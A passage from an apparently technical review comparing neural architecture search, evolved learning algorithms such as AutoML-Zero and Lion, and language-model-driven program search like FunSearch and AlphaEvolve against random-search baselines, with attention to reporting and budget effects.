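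As in hyperparameter tuning, a small gap in error can correspond to a large difference in search budget. Going from 24 random designs to 700 cut the error by 0.26 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.2 points between designs, and matching DARTS by random draws alone would take roughly 100 times as many designs as the 700. This estimate is very rough because it depends on the extreme tail of the distribution and because the same architecture's error varies by 0.13 points between training runs. Li and Talwalkar recommended that the field report such multiples of random search.

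Their paper is as much about incomplete reporting as about search. They examined 12 papers that had introduced new architecture-search methods at three leading conferences since 2018. To see whether the results could be reproduced exactly, they looked for the search code, the final evaluation code, the random seeds and an account of any extra tuning. Six had released their search code, but none had released the seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of the results exactly. All but two reported only the best architecture, presumably from a single search. That makes a fair comparison difficult, because when results are noisy, a method with more attempts tends to get a higher best score even if it is no better.

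The noise in comparing architectures could be severe. In one rerun of DARTS, four searches each produced a cell, and the one that looked best after 100 passes through the training data was the worst of the four after 600.

### Other checks

Real and colleagues had already run a more careful comparison than most, testing evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in the same search space on the same hardware. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached about the same final accuracy, evolution got there sooner, and both beat random search. A survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2019) reports final errors on CIFAR-10 of roughly 3.5% for the two stronger methods and 4% for random search. The gap was about two percentage points on the small networks used during the search, so most of it disappeared when the researchers scaled up the best ones. Random search also had to train every candidate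 in full, and Li and Talwalkar object that early stopping would have made it far faster.

Here random search did as well as the directed method, and learning from the scores gave the controller no visible gain in final accuracy.

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2020), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues isolated the effect of the search by comparing architectures found by leading methods with ones picked at random from the same space and trained the same way. On average, the two groups performed about equally. The researchers attributed this partly to weight sharing, which ranked candidates so differently from full training that a search could follow its scores faithfully and still choose an architecture no better than a random one.

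*NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2020) compared eight methods with the average random architecture on five data sets, and many struggled to beat it. The tricks used to train published networks, such as blanking out part of each training image, affected reported accuracy more than the choice of architecture did. A new method could therefore beat an older one because of better training, without searching any better. Within the DARTS search space, accuracies were so close that changing the random seed could change how the architectures ranked. The fixed, human-designed plan for stacking the cells also affected accuracy more than the operations inside them.

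Blind local search also did well under some conditions. White, Nolen and Savani tested it on tabular benchmarks, which record the score of every architecture in a small space after training. Their version, which checks every neighbour before each move, matched or beat many of the leading algorithms. It did worse when the scores were noisy, because noise creates false peaks where the search stops. Local search is easier in spaces this small, and it did poorly in the DARTS space, which is vastly larger.

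### Had experts already done the searching?

The usual explanation is that experts had filled the search spaces with good designs. They chose operations known to work and a plan for stacking cells taken from successful networks, so most cells were decent and any search method had little to gain.

If this is right, the gap should be small in such spaces and larger in spaces where good designs are scarce. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects results that allow a partial test, covering seven classification tasks with unusual data, such as predicting the result of a chess game from the board position. The table gives the average error over the seven tasks for three search spaces. DARTS is the cell space described above, Bonsai-Net comes with its own gradient-based method for pruning a network, and einspace is a very broad space that builds networks from basic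 operations according to a grammar.

| Search space | Random search | Another search of the same space |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 17.6% | 17.6% (PC-DARTS, a gradient method) |
| Bonsai-Net | 51.9% | 17.3% (gradient-based pruning) |
| einspace, from scratch | 39.8% | 35.3% (regularized evolution) |
| einspace, starting from ResNet-18 | – | 19.9% (regularized evolution) |

In the DARTS space, random search and gradient search tie. In einspace, a broader space where each search from scratch had 1,000 evaluations, evolution beats random search by 4.5 points on average, although random search did better on four of the seven tasks, one of them narrowly. Evolution does far better with half as many evaluations when it starts from ResNet-18, a standard network designed by people. ResNet-18 with no search has an average error of 26.2%, which is lower than either search from scratch reached with 1,000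 evaluations.

The Bonsai-Net row doesn't fit the simple version of the explanation. People designed that search space too, yet random search fails badly in it, and a directed method does about as well as anything in the table. The expertise that goes into a search space helps random search only if it makes good designs more common. It can instead produce a space that suits one search method but in which a random draw is usually poor. The gradient methods and random search also had different budgets, so the rows show where the large differences are but not the exact gains at equal budget.

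### When a language model builds the space

Jeong and colleagues then replaced the human designer of the search space with a language model. Their system, AgentNAS, works in three phases. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes up to 160 architectures, with training settings for each, and receives the results as it goes. In the second, it splits the best architecture into up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, such as a different kind of block for one stage of the network. In the third, a conventional search tries combinations of these alternatives, again with at most 160 evaluations.

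Jeong and colleagues ran this last phase on six tasks with both regularized evolution and random search, and each method won three. Evolution won by larger margins. Its error on Spherical, which uses photographs projected onto a sphere, was 38.7% against 44.0% for random search, and it led by two to three points on two other tasks. On the tasks scored by error rate, random search's wins were by less than a point. Each of these results came from a single run. When the team repeated the full pipeline with evolution ten times, the results varied by more than the gap between the two methods on every task except Spherical. On Spherical, the evolution run that beat random search was one of the best of the ten, and the ten runs averaged 45.2%, slightly worse than random search's single result.

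The choice of search space made a much larger difference. Random search with 160 evaluations in the language model's space had an error of 0.5% on a language-identification task and 11.3% on CIFARTile, where the task is to count the kinds of object in four tiled photographs. Random search with 1,000 evaluations in einspace had errors of 13.0% and 69.1% on the same tasks. Part of this gap is not due to the architectures, because the model had already used its own evaluations to find a good starting point. It also chose the training settings, with 200 and 300 passes through the data, compared with 64 for einspace.

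A fairer test starts from the same published network in both cases. After 160 evaluations of evolution in a space that the language model built around that network, the error on CIFARTile fell to 22.0%, compared with 39.4% after 500 evaluations in einspace. The error on Spherical also improved, from 66.4% to 53.5%. Einspace did slightly better on the three other tasks where the comparison was possible. A language model can therefore do some of the work that experts did for the older spaces, but not reliably. When a smaller model, Qwen3.6, built the space instead, some of the alternatives it wrote were defective, and the search that followed raised the error on the language task from 2.4% to 52.9%.

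The final search can also select only from the options written for the slots. For Darcy Flow, a fluid problem, all of Sonnet's alternatives for the main layers kept the same channel mixing, and the search brought no improvement. Claude Opus included a lighter design, which the search selected, and this improved the result.

### Agents against random draws

Other recent systems use language models to propose architectures throughout the search, rather than switching to a conventional method. Only some of their developers have compared them with a blind baseline.

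*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyses 27 days of work by two agents, one running Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos, choosing among six pretrained networks for processing the video, five for tracking events over time, and many training settings. After 50 trials, the agents' best average precision was 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. After 100 trials, the agents had not improved and random search had reached 0.975, which halved the gap. Random search would still need more than twice as many trials to match the score the agents reached in 50.

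But the agents had completed more than 7,000 experiments before these 50 trials, which Li excludes because they finished before the last of four software bugs was fixed. The agents had spent ten days on networks made for still images before they tried V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video, which appears in all of the top 100 designs. Random search started without that history and picked V-JEPA 2 only about one time in six. However, its search space already included V-JEPA 2, so if finding that network was the agents' main achievement, the baseline didn't have to make that discovery itself.

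Li also drew at random from the designs that the agents had proposed after the bug fixes. The best of 50 such draws averaged 0.988, slightly above what the agents had reached in their original order. This shows that nearly all of the agents' advantage over ordinary random search came from the region of the space they proposed designs in. The agents may still have learned as they went, because the random draws could include designs that they proposed only later. The absolute scores are doubtful, because Li gives the best score of the whole campaign as 0.9245, which is lower than every figure in this comparison.

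Wijaya (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*. An agent using GPT-5.4 edited the training script of a small transformer in runs of about 100 five-minute experiments, and Wijaya compared the agent with random search over the same number of architectures. The data were English text, proteins, and drug-like molecules written as strings of characters. The agent's best score improved significantly faster than random search's on the molecules, but not on the text or the proteins.

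Even the win on molecules may have little to do with architecture. Random search could vary only the architecture, while the agent could also change learning rates and other training settings. A second agent, which Wijaya allowed to change only those settings, beat the first on molecules, so the freedom to change them could explain the first agent's whole lead over random search. On text, architecture changes accounted for 81% of the agent's improvement over the default, but its lead over random search was not statistically significant. With only five runs of the agent and three of random search, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage.

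*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports a larger gap. In it, a language model trained by reinforcement learning changes the architecture and optimizer of a small language model overnight. The human starting point scored 2.847 bits per byte, where lower is better. Random search reached 2.791 in 93 experiments, an ordinary language model reached 2.734 in 88, and the trained agent reached 2.681 in 101. Random search got about a third of the agent's improvement. The system also aborted 54% of its experiments because they looked unpromising, so better proposals may not account for the full difference.

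*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim. Its system, ASI-Arch, searched for new linear attention designs. Standard attention keeps a record of every earlier word. Linear attention replaces that growing record with a memory of fixed size, and designs differ mainly in what the memory keeps and how they revise and retrieve it (*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, and the paper reports 105 architectures that beat the strongest baselines at a medium scale. The best of the five tested at a larger scale averaged 52.0% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet, the human design the search started from, and 51.4% for Mamba2, a strong human-designed competitor.

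ASI-Arch was not compared with a blind search. The only other search tested was OpenEvolve, a general program for code evolution, which used the same language model and the same budget of 120 attempts. ASI-Arch cut the training loss by 6.4% relative to DeltaNet, while OpenEvolve cut it by 0.9%. But 37% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid result, compared with 8% of OpenEvolve's, so ASI-Arch had over four times as many designs to choose from. The comparison shows that checking and debugging code is valuable, but it doesn't measure how much either system gained over random changes.

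Xu and colleagues report that the number of successful architectures grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and take this as a sign that more computing power reliably brings more discoveries. Independent draws from a fixed distribution would also produce linear growth, since each draw has the same chance of success. If the system had been getting better at proposing designs, growth should have sped up. In one of two later reruns, the best score did not improve between the 20th result and the 100th, which would happen one time in five with independent draws.

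The proposals were still not blind. The system could look up about 150 notes from about 100 research papers, and when a language model traced the origin of each design idea, it attributed 52% to those papers, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10% to neither. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from earlier experiments was 45%, which is weak evidence that feedback helped. More than three quarters of all the experiments passed the first screening against DeltaNet, so good designs were common by that modest standard. As in the older cell spaces, much of the expertise was in place before the search began.

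*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents the same architecture results, with identical benchmark scores, as part of a broader system. It reports training the largest models on 100 billion tokens, whereas the earlier paper reports 15 billion. It also compares ways of running the search, including one that picks earlier programs at random to build on, but only on the problem of packing circles into a square. Even with random selection, a language model writes every new program.

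A blind baseline for architectures would take relatively little compute. ASI-Arch's 1,773 small experiments took about 10,000 GPU hours, so 120 random variants of DeltaNet would take fewer than 700. These variants could be made by randomly editing DeltaNet's code or by choosing randomly among known components. The two baselines would probably give very different results, because most random edits would fail to run, using almost no compute, while most combinations of known components would work.

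## Evolving learning algorithms from elementary operations

Random search did well on cell-based architectures because experts had already filled the search space with workable designs. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues at Google, 2020) instead searched for whole learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations, without supplying any layers, gradients or training rules. Good designs are extremely rare in this space, and the team measured their frequency.

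### A program in three parts

Each candidate is a short program with three functions. *Setup* runs once and sets the starting values. *Predict* receives the features of one example, such as the pixels of a photograph, and predicts its label. *Learn* then receives the correct label and can change anything in the program's memory, which holds a few numbers, vectors and matrices. To score a program, the evaluator runs Setup, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, and then runs Predict alone on held-out examples. No part of the memory is reserved for weights or a learning rate, so a program learns only if Learn happens to write useful values where Predict will read them.

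The instructions come from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sines, matrix products, averages and random numbers. Real and colleagues left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the features, needs one instruction in Predict and four in Learn. Those four subtract the prediction from the label to get the error, multiply the error by a learning rate, multiply the result by the features, and add that product to the weights.

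The search uses regularized evolution, as in architecture search. A mutation inserts or removes a random instruction, rewrites a whole function at random, or changes one argument of an instruction, such as the memory address it reads from. Mutations don't depend on what the program does or why it scored badly, so they are blind, and only selection directs the search.

### How rare the good programs are

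Real and colleagues ran long random searches on simple regression tasks and counted the acceptable programs, meaning those with lower error than a hand-designed reference. They then ran many small evolution experiments with the same total number of evaluations. They counted at most one acceptable program per evolution experiment, because one success can leave many copies in a population. This limit understates evolution's success rate.

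In the linear tasks, the label is a weighted sum of eight features, and the affine tasks add a constant to that sum. For each kind of task, one version of the search had to find the whole program, and an easier version had to find only the Learn function. The last column of the table is the first column of numbers divided by the second.

| What the search had to find | Random programs per acceptable one | Evolution's success rate relative to random search | Programs per success with evolution |
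|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Learn only | 1 million | 2.9 | 340,000 |
| Linear, whole program | 10 million | 5.6 | 1.8 million |
| Affine, Learn only | 1 billion | 150 | 6.7 million |
| Affine, whole program | 1 trillion | 23,000 | 43 million |

The ratios are budget multipliers that grow quickly as good programs become rarer. From the first row to the last, the number of programs needed rises a millionfold for random search but only about 125-fold for evolution. Model-based hyperparameter tuners choose their trials with far more sophisticated methods, yet their multipliers were sometimes less than two. Evolution's much larger multiplier here comes from feedback alone, in a space where random programs almost always fail.

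Even these densities come from a simplified search space. Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the length of each function to match that solution. They note that random search would have found no solutions without these restrictions.

On a harder task, random search found nothing even with such restrictions. The task was to find a program that could reproduce the labels generated by a small "teacher" neural network with random weights. Evolution succeeded using 1,000 parallel processes. With only one teacher, it wrote that teacher's weights into the program. With 100 different teachers this no longer worked, and evolution arrived at a program that learns the weights by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients through a network's layers. Because random search never succeeded, the experiment could not establish an upper limit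 for the multiplier on this task.

### What evolution does with partial discoveries

The affine tasks suggest that the gap widens because evolution can build a program in stages. It can first find a program that learns the weighted sum, which already lowers the error, and add the constant later. Random search has to produce the weighted sum, the constant and the rules for learning both in a single draw. Adding the constant made finding the whole program about 100,000 times harder for random search but only about 24 times harder for evolution. The same effect appeared in the seven-part design, where a score that rewarded partial success removed the need for most of the trials.

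Longer runs on image data show a sequence of such steps. *AutoML-Zero* (Real and Liang, 2020), a blog post on the project, reports that the first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. Later programs learned their weights by a flawed form of gradient descent, which further mutations soon corrected. A series of changes then improved both prediction and learning. Each version was useful enough to survive until the next change.

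Evolution can also keep changes that have no immediate benefit. Many mutations leave the score unchanged, for example by adding an instruction whose result is never used. Real and colleagues kept the resulting programs in the population because a later mutation might make the program use that result. A local search that accepted only improvements would discard these programs and get stuck more easily when two changes help only in combination.

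Selecting programs by score also favoured techniques that suited the task. In one test, all runs started from the same two-layer network. When programs had only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved to add noise inside the network, which helps to prevent overfitting. None of the 30 control runs with 800 examples did. When training was short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was ten times longer. Mutations were equally random in every run, so selection caused these differences.

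### A classifier from empty programs

In the main experiment, evolution started from empty programs and could use 58 operations in Predict and Learn. It ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. *automl zero humies competition entry*, Real, Liang and colleagues' submission for a prize in evolutionary computing, puts the number of programs evaluated in a single experiment at a trillion.

Each task was to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, such as cats and trucks, so guessing would give 50% and the results aren't comparable with the ten-class errors in architecture search. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes the search had not used. The best program reached 84.06% on the final test, against 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear model. Real and colleagues gave the hand-designed models as much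 compute for tuning as the evolved program used for both discovery and tuning. The evolved program also beat the two-layer network on three other image collections, by 0.4 to 3 points.

Four features of the program contributed to its accuracy. It adds noise to its input, multiplies features together, rescales each gradient to a fixed length, and makes predictions with the sum of all its past weights. Removing the last feature lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, more than removing any of the others. Researchers had already invented all these techniques, or close equivalents, and Real and Liang acknowledged that the search had yet to produce a fundamentally new algorithm. The search space also couldn't express convolutions, which apply the same small filter across an image and were already standard in image recognition. The 1.8-point gain is therefore over a human design of similar simplicity and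 is little evidence of how the search compares with the best that people could do.

People also did a good deal to make the search possible. They used random projections to shrink each photograph from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, so that one core could evaluate thousands of programs per second. They also added four improvements to the basic evolution: the processes exchanged programs, reused the scores of programs that behaved identically, searched partly on images of handwritten digits, and stopped weak programs early. In a simplified experiment with 1,000 processes, none of the 30 runs of basic evolution beat a plain neural network, while 53% of runs with all four improvements did. With ten processes, no run succeeded, even with the improvements.

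Researchers had more work to do after the search. Some programs computed their learning rate from the length of a vector, which happened to give a suitable value on the small tasks. On full-sized photographs the value was wrong and accuracy could collapse, so a researcher had to find that line of code and replace it with a tunable constant. Researchers also had to delete redundant instructions and remove pieces of code one at a time to learn which ones mattered.

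### Lion, an optimizer evolved from AdamW

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to a narrower, more practical problem. They searched for an optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. The usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (called momentum) and one of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second.

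This search had much more human knowledge built in. The programs were given the gradient and could combine 45 common mathematical functions, and the starting population was all copies of AdamW. Good programs were still rare. Even the best of more than two million random programs did significantly worse than AdamW on a small test task.

Chen and colleagues also pruned the search space. Before training anything, their system inferred the type and shape of every variable and kept mutating until it had a program that would run. It also detected programs that compute the same thing in different ways. By the end of a search, about 89% of candidates matched an earlier program, so reusing the earlier scores cut the computation roughly tenfold. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained only 20,000 to 30,000, each for up to 20 minutes on one Google TPU v2 chip. With repeats and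 restarts, the total came to about 3,000 chip-days.

Two baselines each had four times as much compute as the evolutionary search. One sampled random programs, and the other started from AdamW but could mutate only its numerical constants. Evolution, averaged over five runs, did significantly better than both, so each baseline would need more than four times evolution's compute to match it.

In the first comparison, evolution had an advantage besides its search method, because it started from AdamW and random search did not. The second comparison is fairer, since both searches had the same starting point, and it shows that changing the program's structure helped more than tuning its constants. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the selection loop, because Chen and colleagues did not include a baseline that made random structural changes to AdamW without building on the results.

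A program that did well on the small tasks often did worse on larger ones. In half of 50 runs, this overfitting began early in the search, while the score on the small tasks was still rising. The team therefore tested promising programs on tasks about 10 and then 100 times larger, and kept only those that still beat the baseline. The program they chose contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and other steps that turned out to be unnecessary. After the researchers had simplified it by hand, the result was Lion:

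$$c = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\operatorname{sign}(c) + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $g$ its gradient, $m$ the momentum, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ a penalty on large weights. Apart from the penalty, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, and only the direction depends on the gradients. Lion stores one running average instead of two, which saves memory.

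The two constants, 0.9 and 0.99, let the optimizer keep a long history of gradients while giving extra weight to the newest one. When Chen and colleagues used a single constant for both purposes, the rule did worse than AdamW at training image models. Earlier automated searches for optimizers kept the momentum update fixed, so they could not have found Lion.

Lion's advantage varies with the task. In the original tests, it raised the accuracy of one image transformer on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from 75.5% to 77.4%, but improved an older convolutional network by only 0.1 percentage points. On a much larger image collection, it matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the compute. Language models trained with Lion on a very large body of text had the same perplexity as those trained with a standard optimizer. "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" predicts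 no advantage when each training step uses fewer than 64 examples.

Google used Lion in its advertising systems, and later comparisons of optimizers regularly included it. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), for example, tuned it alongside AdamW and ten others. But Lion doesn't seem to have replaced AdamW as the usual baseline. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) still uses AdamW as the baseline for Muon, a newer optimizer designed by people. Muon won every main comparison on equal data.

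### A trained network orders the candidates

In AutoML-Zero and the search for Lion, blind proposals worked because the score rewarded partial success. DeepCoder, an earlier system for writing short programs, had no such score. It receives five examples of inputs and outputs and searches for a program that reproduces them all. One such program takes a list, keeps only the negative numbers, multiplies them by four, sorts them and reverses the order. The search only checks whether a candidate reproduces the examples, so a program with three of these four steps right gets no credit for them.

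The standard approach is to enumerate programs one after another. In *DeepCoder*, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) used a neural network to put the more likely ones first. They generated many programs with matching examples and trained the network to estimate, from the examples alone, how likely each of 34 building blocks was to appear in the program. In the case above, the outputs are all negative, divisible by four and in descending order, which suggests three of the steps. The search first tries every program that uses only the most likely building blocks and adds the next most likely whenever it fails, so a wrong prediction delays the solution but doesn't rule it out.

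Using fewer building blocks can greatly shorten the search because each step of the program has fewer options. If search time is proportional to $C^T$, where $C$ is the number of building blocks and $T$ is the number of steps, then reducing the building blocks from 34 to ten makes the search for a three-step program $3.4^3$, or about 39, times faster.

Balog and colleagues measured speed-ups of about that size on 500 three-step problems, each with about two million possible programs. To solve 20% of the problems, the enumeration needed a time limit of 80 milliseconds without the network and 1.3 milliseconds with it, a 62-fold speed-up. To solve 60%, it needed 861 and 27 milliseconds, a 32-fold speed-up. A simpler search, which used the predictions only to decide which function to try first at each step, was 15 and 2.9 times faster with the network at the same two thresholds. Both searches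 gained less from the network on the slower problems, presumably because these include the ones where its predictions were poor.

The baseline tried building blocks in order of how common they are overall, so it wasn't completely blind. The speed-ups therefore measure what the network learned from each problem's own examples. They exclude the time spent training the network, which is worthwhile only for someone with many problems to solve. With five-step programs, of which there are about ten billion, the baseline enumeration reached the 10,000-second time limit in two cases, so those comparisons give only lower bounds on the speed-up.

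*Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning* (2017) introduced Neo, which uses logical deduction to identify why a program failed and rule out others that would fail for the same reason. Neo used the same kind of neural network as DeepCoder, along with hand-written descriptions of what each function does. On problems with at least five components, Neo solved more than the paper's reimplementation of DeepCoder, which solved 32%.

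### Language models and reinforcement learning algorithms

A language model can supply this kind of prior knowledge without special training, and can write the whole program. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared language-model proposals with other ways of discovering algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error from rewards. Goldie and colleagues searched for replacements for several parts of the training procedure. Most searches used a simulated four-legged robot or a set of simplified Atari games, and the team then tested the results in other environments too.

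One method represents the new component as a neural network and mostly trains it with evolution strategies, which need no gradient. Another prompts a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to improve a hand-designed algorithm and shows it how its earlier proposals performed. This second method needs to test only tens of candidates, compared with thousands for evolutionary methods.

| Component | Language model's proposals compared with the trained network |
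|---|---|
| Penalty on large changes in the agent's behaviour | Worse in the environments used for the search, better in new ones |
| Optimizer with a few familiar inputs | Much better in both |
| Optimizer with many unusual inputs | Failed |
| The same optimizer with a memory of earlier steps | Better in new environments |
| Complete rule for updating the agent | Not tested, for lack of a suitable starting algorithm |

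The language model did best on subjects its training data probably covered well, such as ordinary optimizers. When the optimizer had many unusual inputs, the model couldn't use them properly even with an explanation of each, and many of its programs produced errors. In the version with memory, its best proposal was very similar to Adam, the hand-designed optimizer it had started from. Later attempts to use more of the inputs made performance much worse.

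Goldie and colleagues also tried copying the trained networks into other forms. A second network of the same size, trained to imitate the first, sometimes did better in new environments and needed no further trials. Formulas fitted to the network's behaviour were mostly disappointing, especially with many inputs.

The language model's successes partly reflect human design. Its starting algorithms already worked in many environments, and its optimizers, unlike the trained networks, used a learning rate tuned separately for each environment. Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once because of the computation required, so another run might have changed some of the rankings.

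They left out direct evolution of programs for the same reason. The search for Lion took about 30,000 evaluations per run, and in reinforcement learning each evaluation requires a slow simulation. As a result, the language model and its main competitor differed in starting point and in the kind of object they searched for, as well as in how they made proposals. The experiment can't show how many random edits to the same starting program would be needed to match one of the language model's suggestions.

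## Program search with language models: evolution against independent sampling

Goldie and colleagues asked a language model to improve a working algorithm a few dozen times. In code evolution, the model gets the same request hundreds or thousands of times. The results of code evolution could come from the model's knowledge, from the selection loop, or from both. A few researchers have tested how much the model contributes by replacing it with random edits. More researchers have tested the selection loop by removing it, and their results conflict.

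### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch and applied it to the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each of $n$ dimensions. The researchers wrote an evaluator, which checks a set and counts its points, and a skeleton program, which keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch only had to find the function that sets the priorities, starting from one that ranks all points equally.

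In each round, the system picks two earlier priority functions, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them in a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one as version 1, and adds the header of version 2 with no body. The language model writes version 2, and the evaluator runs it inside the skeleton. If version 2 produces a valid set within the time limit, the system stores it with its score. The system keeps the stored programs in separate populations, called islands, so that one early success can't take over the search. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

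With about a million samples per experiment, FunSearch found a 512-point cap set in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, but only in 4 of 140 runs. On a related problem, the search raised a lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the improvement came after people had narrowed the search.

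Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve as a substantial enhancement of FunSearch. It uses a similar loop with larger programs and better models. FunSearch evolves one function of 10 to 20 lines and needs millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve can edit files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands. At each step, AlphaEvolve samples a parent program and some others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from their code, scores and outputs, plus any background the user supplies. One of two Gemini models then proposes edits, each giving a piece of existing code and its replacement. The system applies the edits and tests the new program on easy cases first, so that bad programs fail quickly.

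On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for this setting, which dated from 1969. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported better bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling salesman problem. These results show that the whole system works, but they don't isolate the contribution of the evolutionary loop.

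Novikov and colleagues removed one part of their system at a time and tested it on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Results got worse when the model always edited the initial program, when the prompt left out background information, when the system could evolve only one function, and when it used only a small model. The first change removes the selection loop, so evolution helped on both tasks. However, both tasks suit evolution, because the matrix program went through 15 successive edits and because, as Gideoni and colleagues point out, a model's first answer to the kissing number problem usually lists the spheres directly without building on known constructions.

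### Replacing random mutation with a language model

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared random mutation with a small language model trained on code changes from GitHub. Each had to repair a short function in one edit. The function was meant to add four bits and return the remainder after division by two, but the researchers gave it up to five bugs, four of them misnamed variables and the fifth a wrong divisor. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 mutations fixed all five. The language model could fix all five, and its success rate dropped only when the researchers added the divisor bug.

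Random mutation has to get each correction right separately, as in the seven-part design. For a model trained on a lot of code, fixing four misnamed variables is more like fixing one mistake. The experiment probably overstates the model's advantage in a full search, because evolution can fix bugs one at a time if the tests reward partial repairs.

*EvoMO-SR* (2026) evolves formulas to fit data, with a language model making the changes. In one test, the researchers kept the evolutionary loop but replaced the model with a standard random mutation, which swaps a random part of a formula for another random part. On two data sets, averaged over five runs, the language model's formulas were more accurate, including on data outside the range used for fitting. This test directly measures the value of informed changes over random ones, but on a small scale. Random mutations also take almost no compute,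 so a comparison at equal compute would allow many more of them.

The amount a proposer knows can also vary. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) runs the same kind of loop with and without a step that searches the research literature for ideas. On a molecular prediction task, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without the literature search and to 0.815 with it, which is four times the improvement. The search also uses tokens, so part of this gain may come from the larger token budget.

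A disadvantage of using language models to mutate programs is that they tend to repeat themselves. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines a model repeatedly mutating its own output without selection. In one example, the model soon began alternating between two programs. A loop that returns to different earlier programs may therefore help by varying the model's input, apart from any benefit of choosing the best ones.

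### Two baselines and a $20 budget

Gideoni and colleagues compared independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models, and all used the same prompt with few hints. In independent sampling, the model generated separate programs until the budget ran out. In sequential sampling, it generated programs in batches of 20 and was shown three random working programs from the previous batch, with a restart after ten batches. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 steps.

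The nine problems come from the AlphaEvolve paper, and the goal in each is to find numbers or points that make a bound as tight as possible. In the Heilbronn problem, for example, a program places 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

| Problem (better direction) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
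| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
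| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and tied it on two. Independent sampling beat it on two, tied it on two and lost on five, so selection seems to have helped more often than not, though usually by little. Independent sampling was 0.03% worse on minimum overlap, 0.15% on circle packing, 0.9% and 2.4% on the autocorrelation inequalities, and 6% on Heilbronn. Sequential sampling closed the entire Heilbronn gap without choosing programs by score, which suggests that the benefit there came from seeing earlier programs.

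ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each problem because the full comparison cost more than $70 per problem. Another run could easily change some of these results. In a separate test on circle packing with a prompt containing few hints, ShinkaEvolve reached its best-known result in only one of three runs. With its usual prompt, which contains expert advice on packing circles, it did so in all three. But the same advice lowered both baselines' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the advice had been written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

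### A better formulation of the uncertainty inequality

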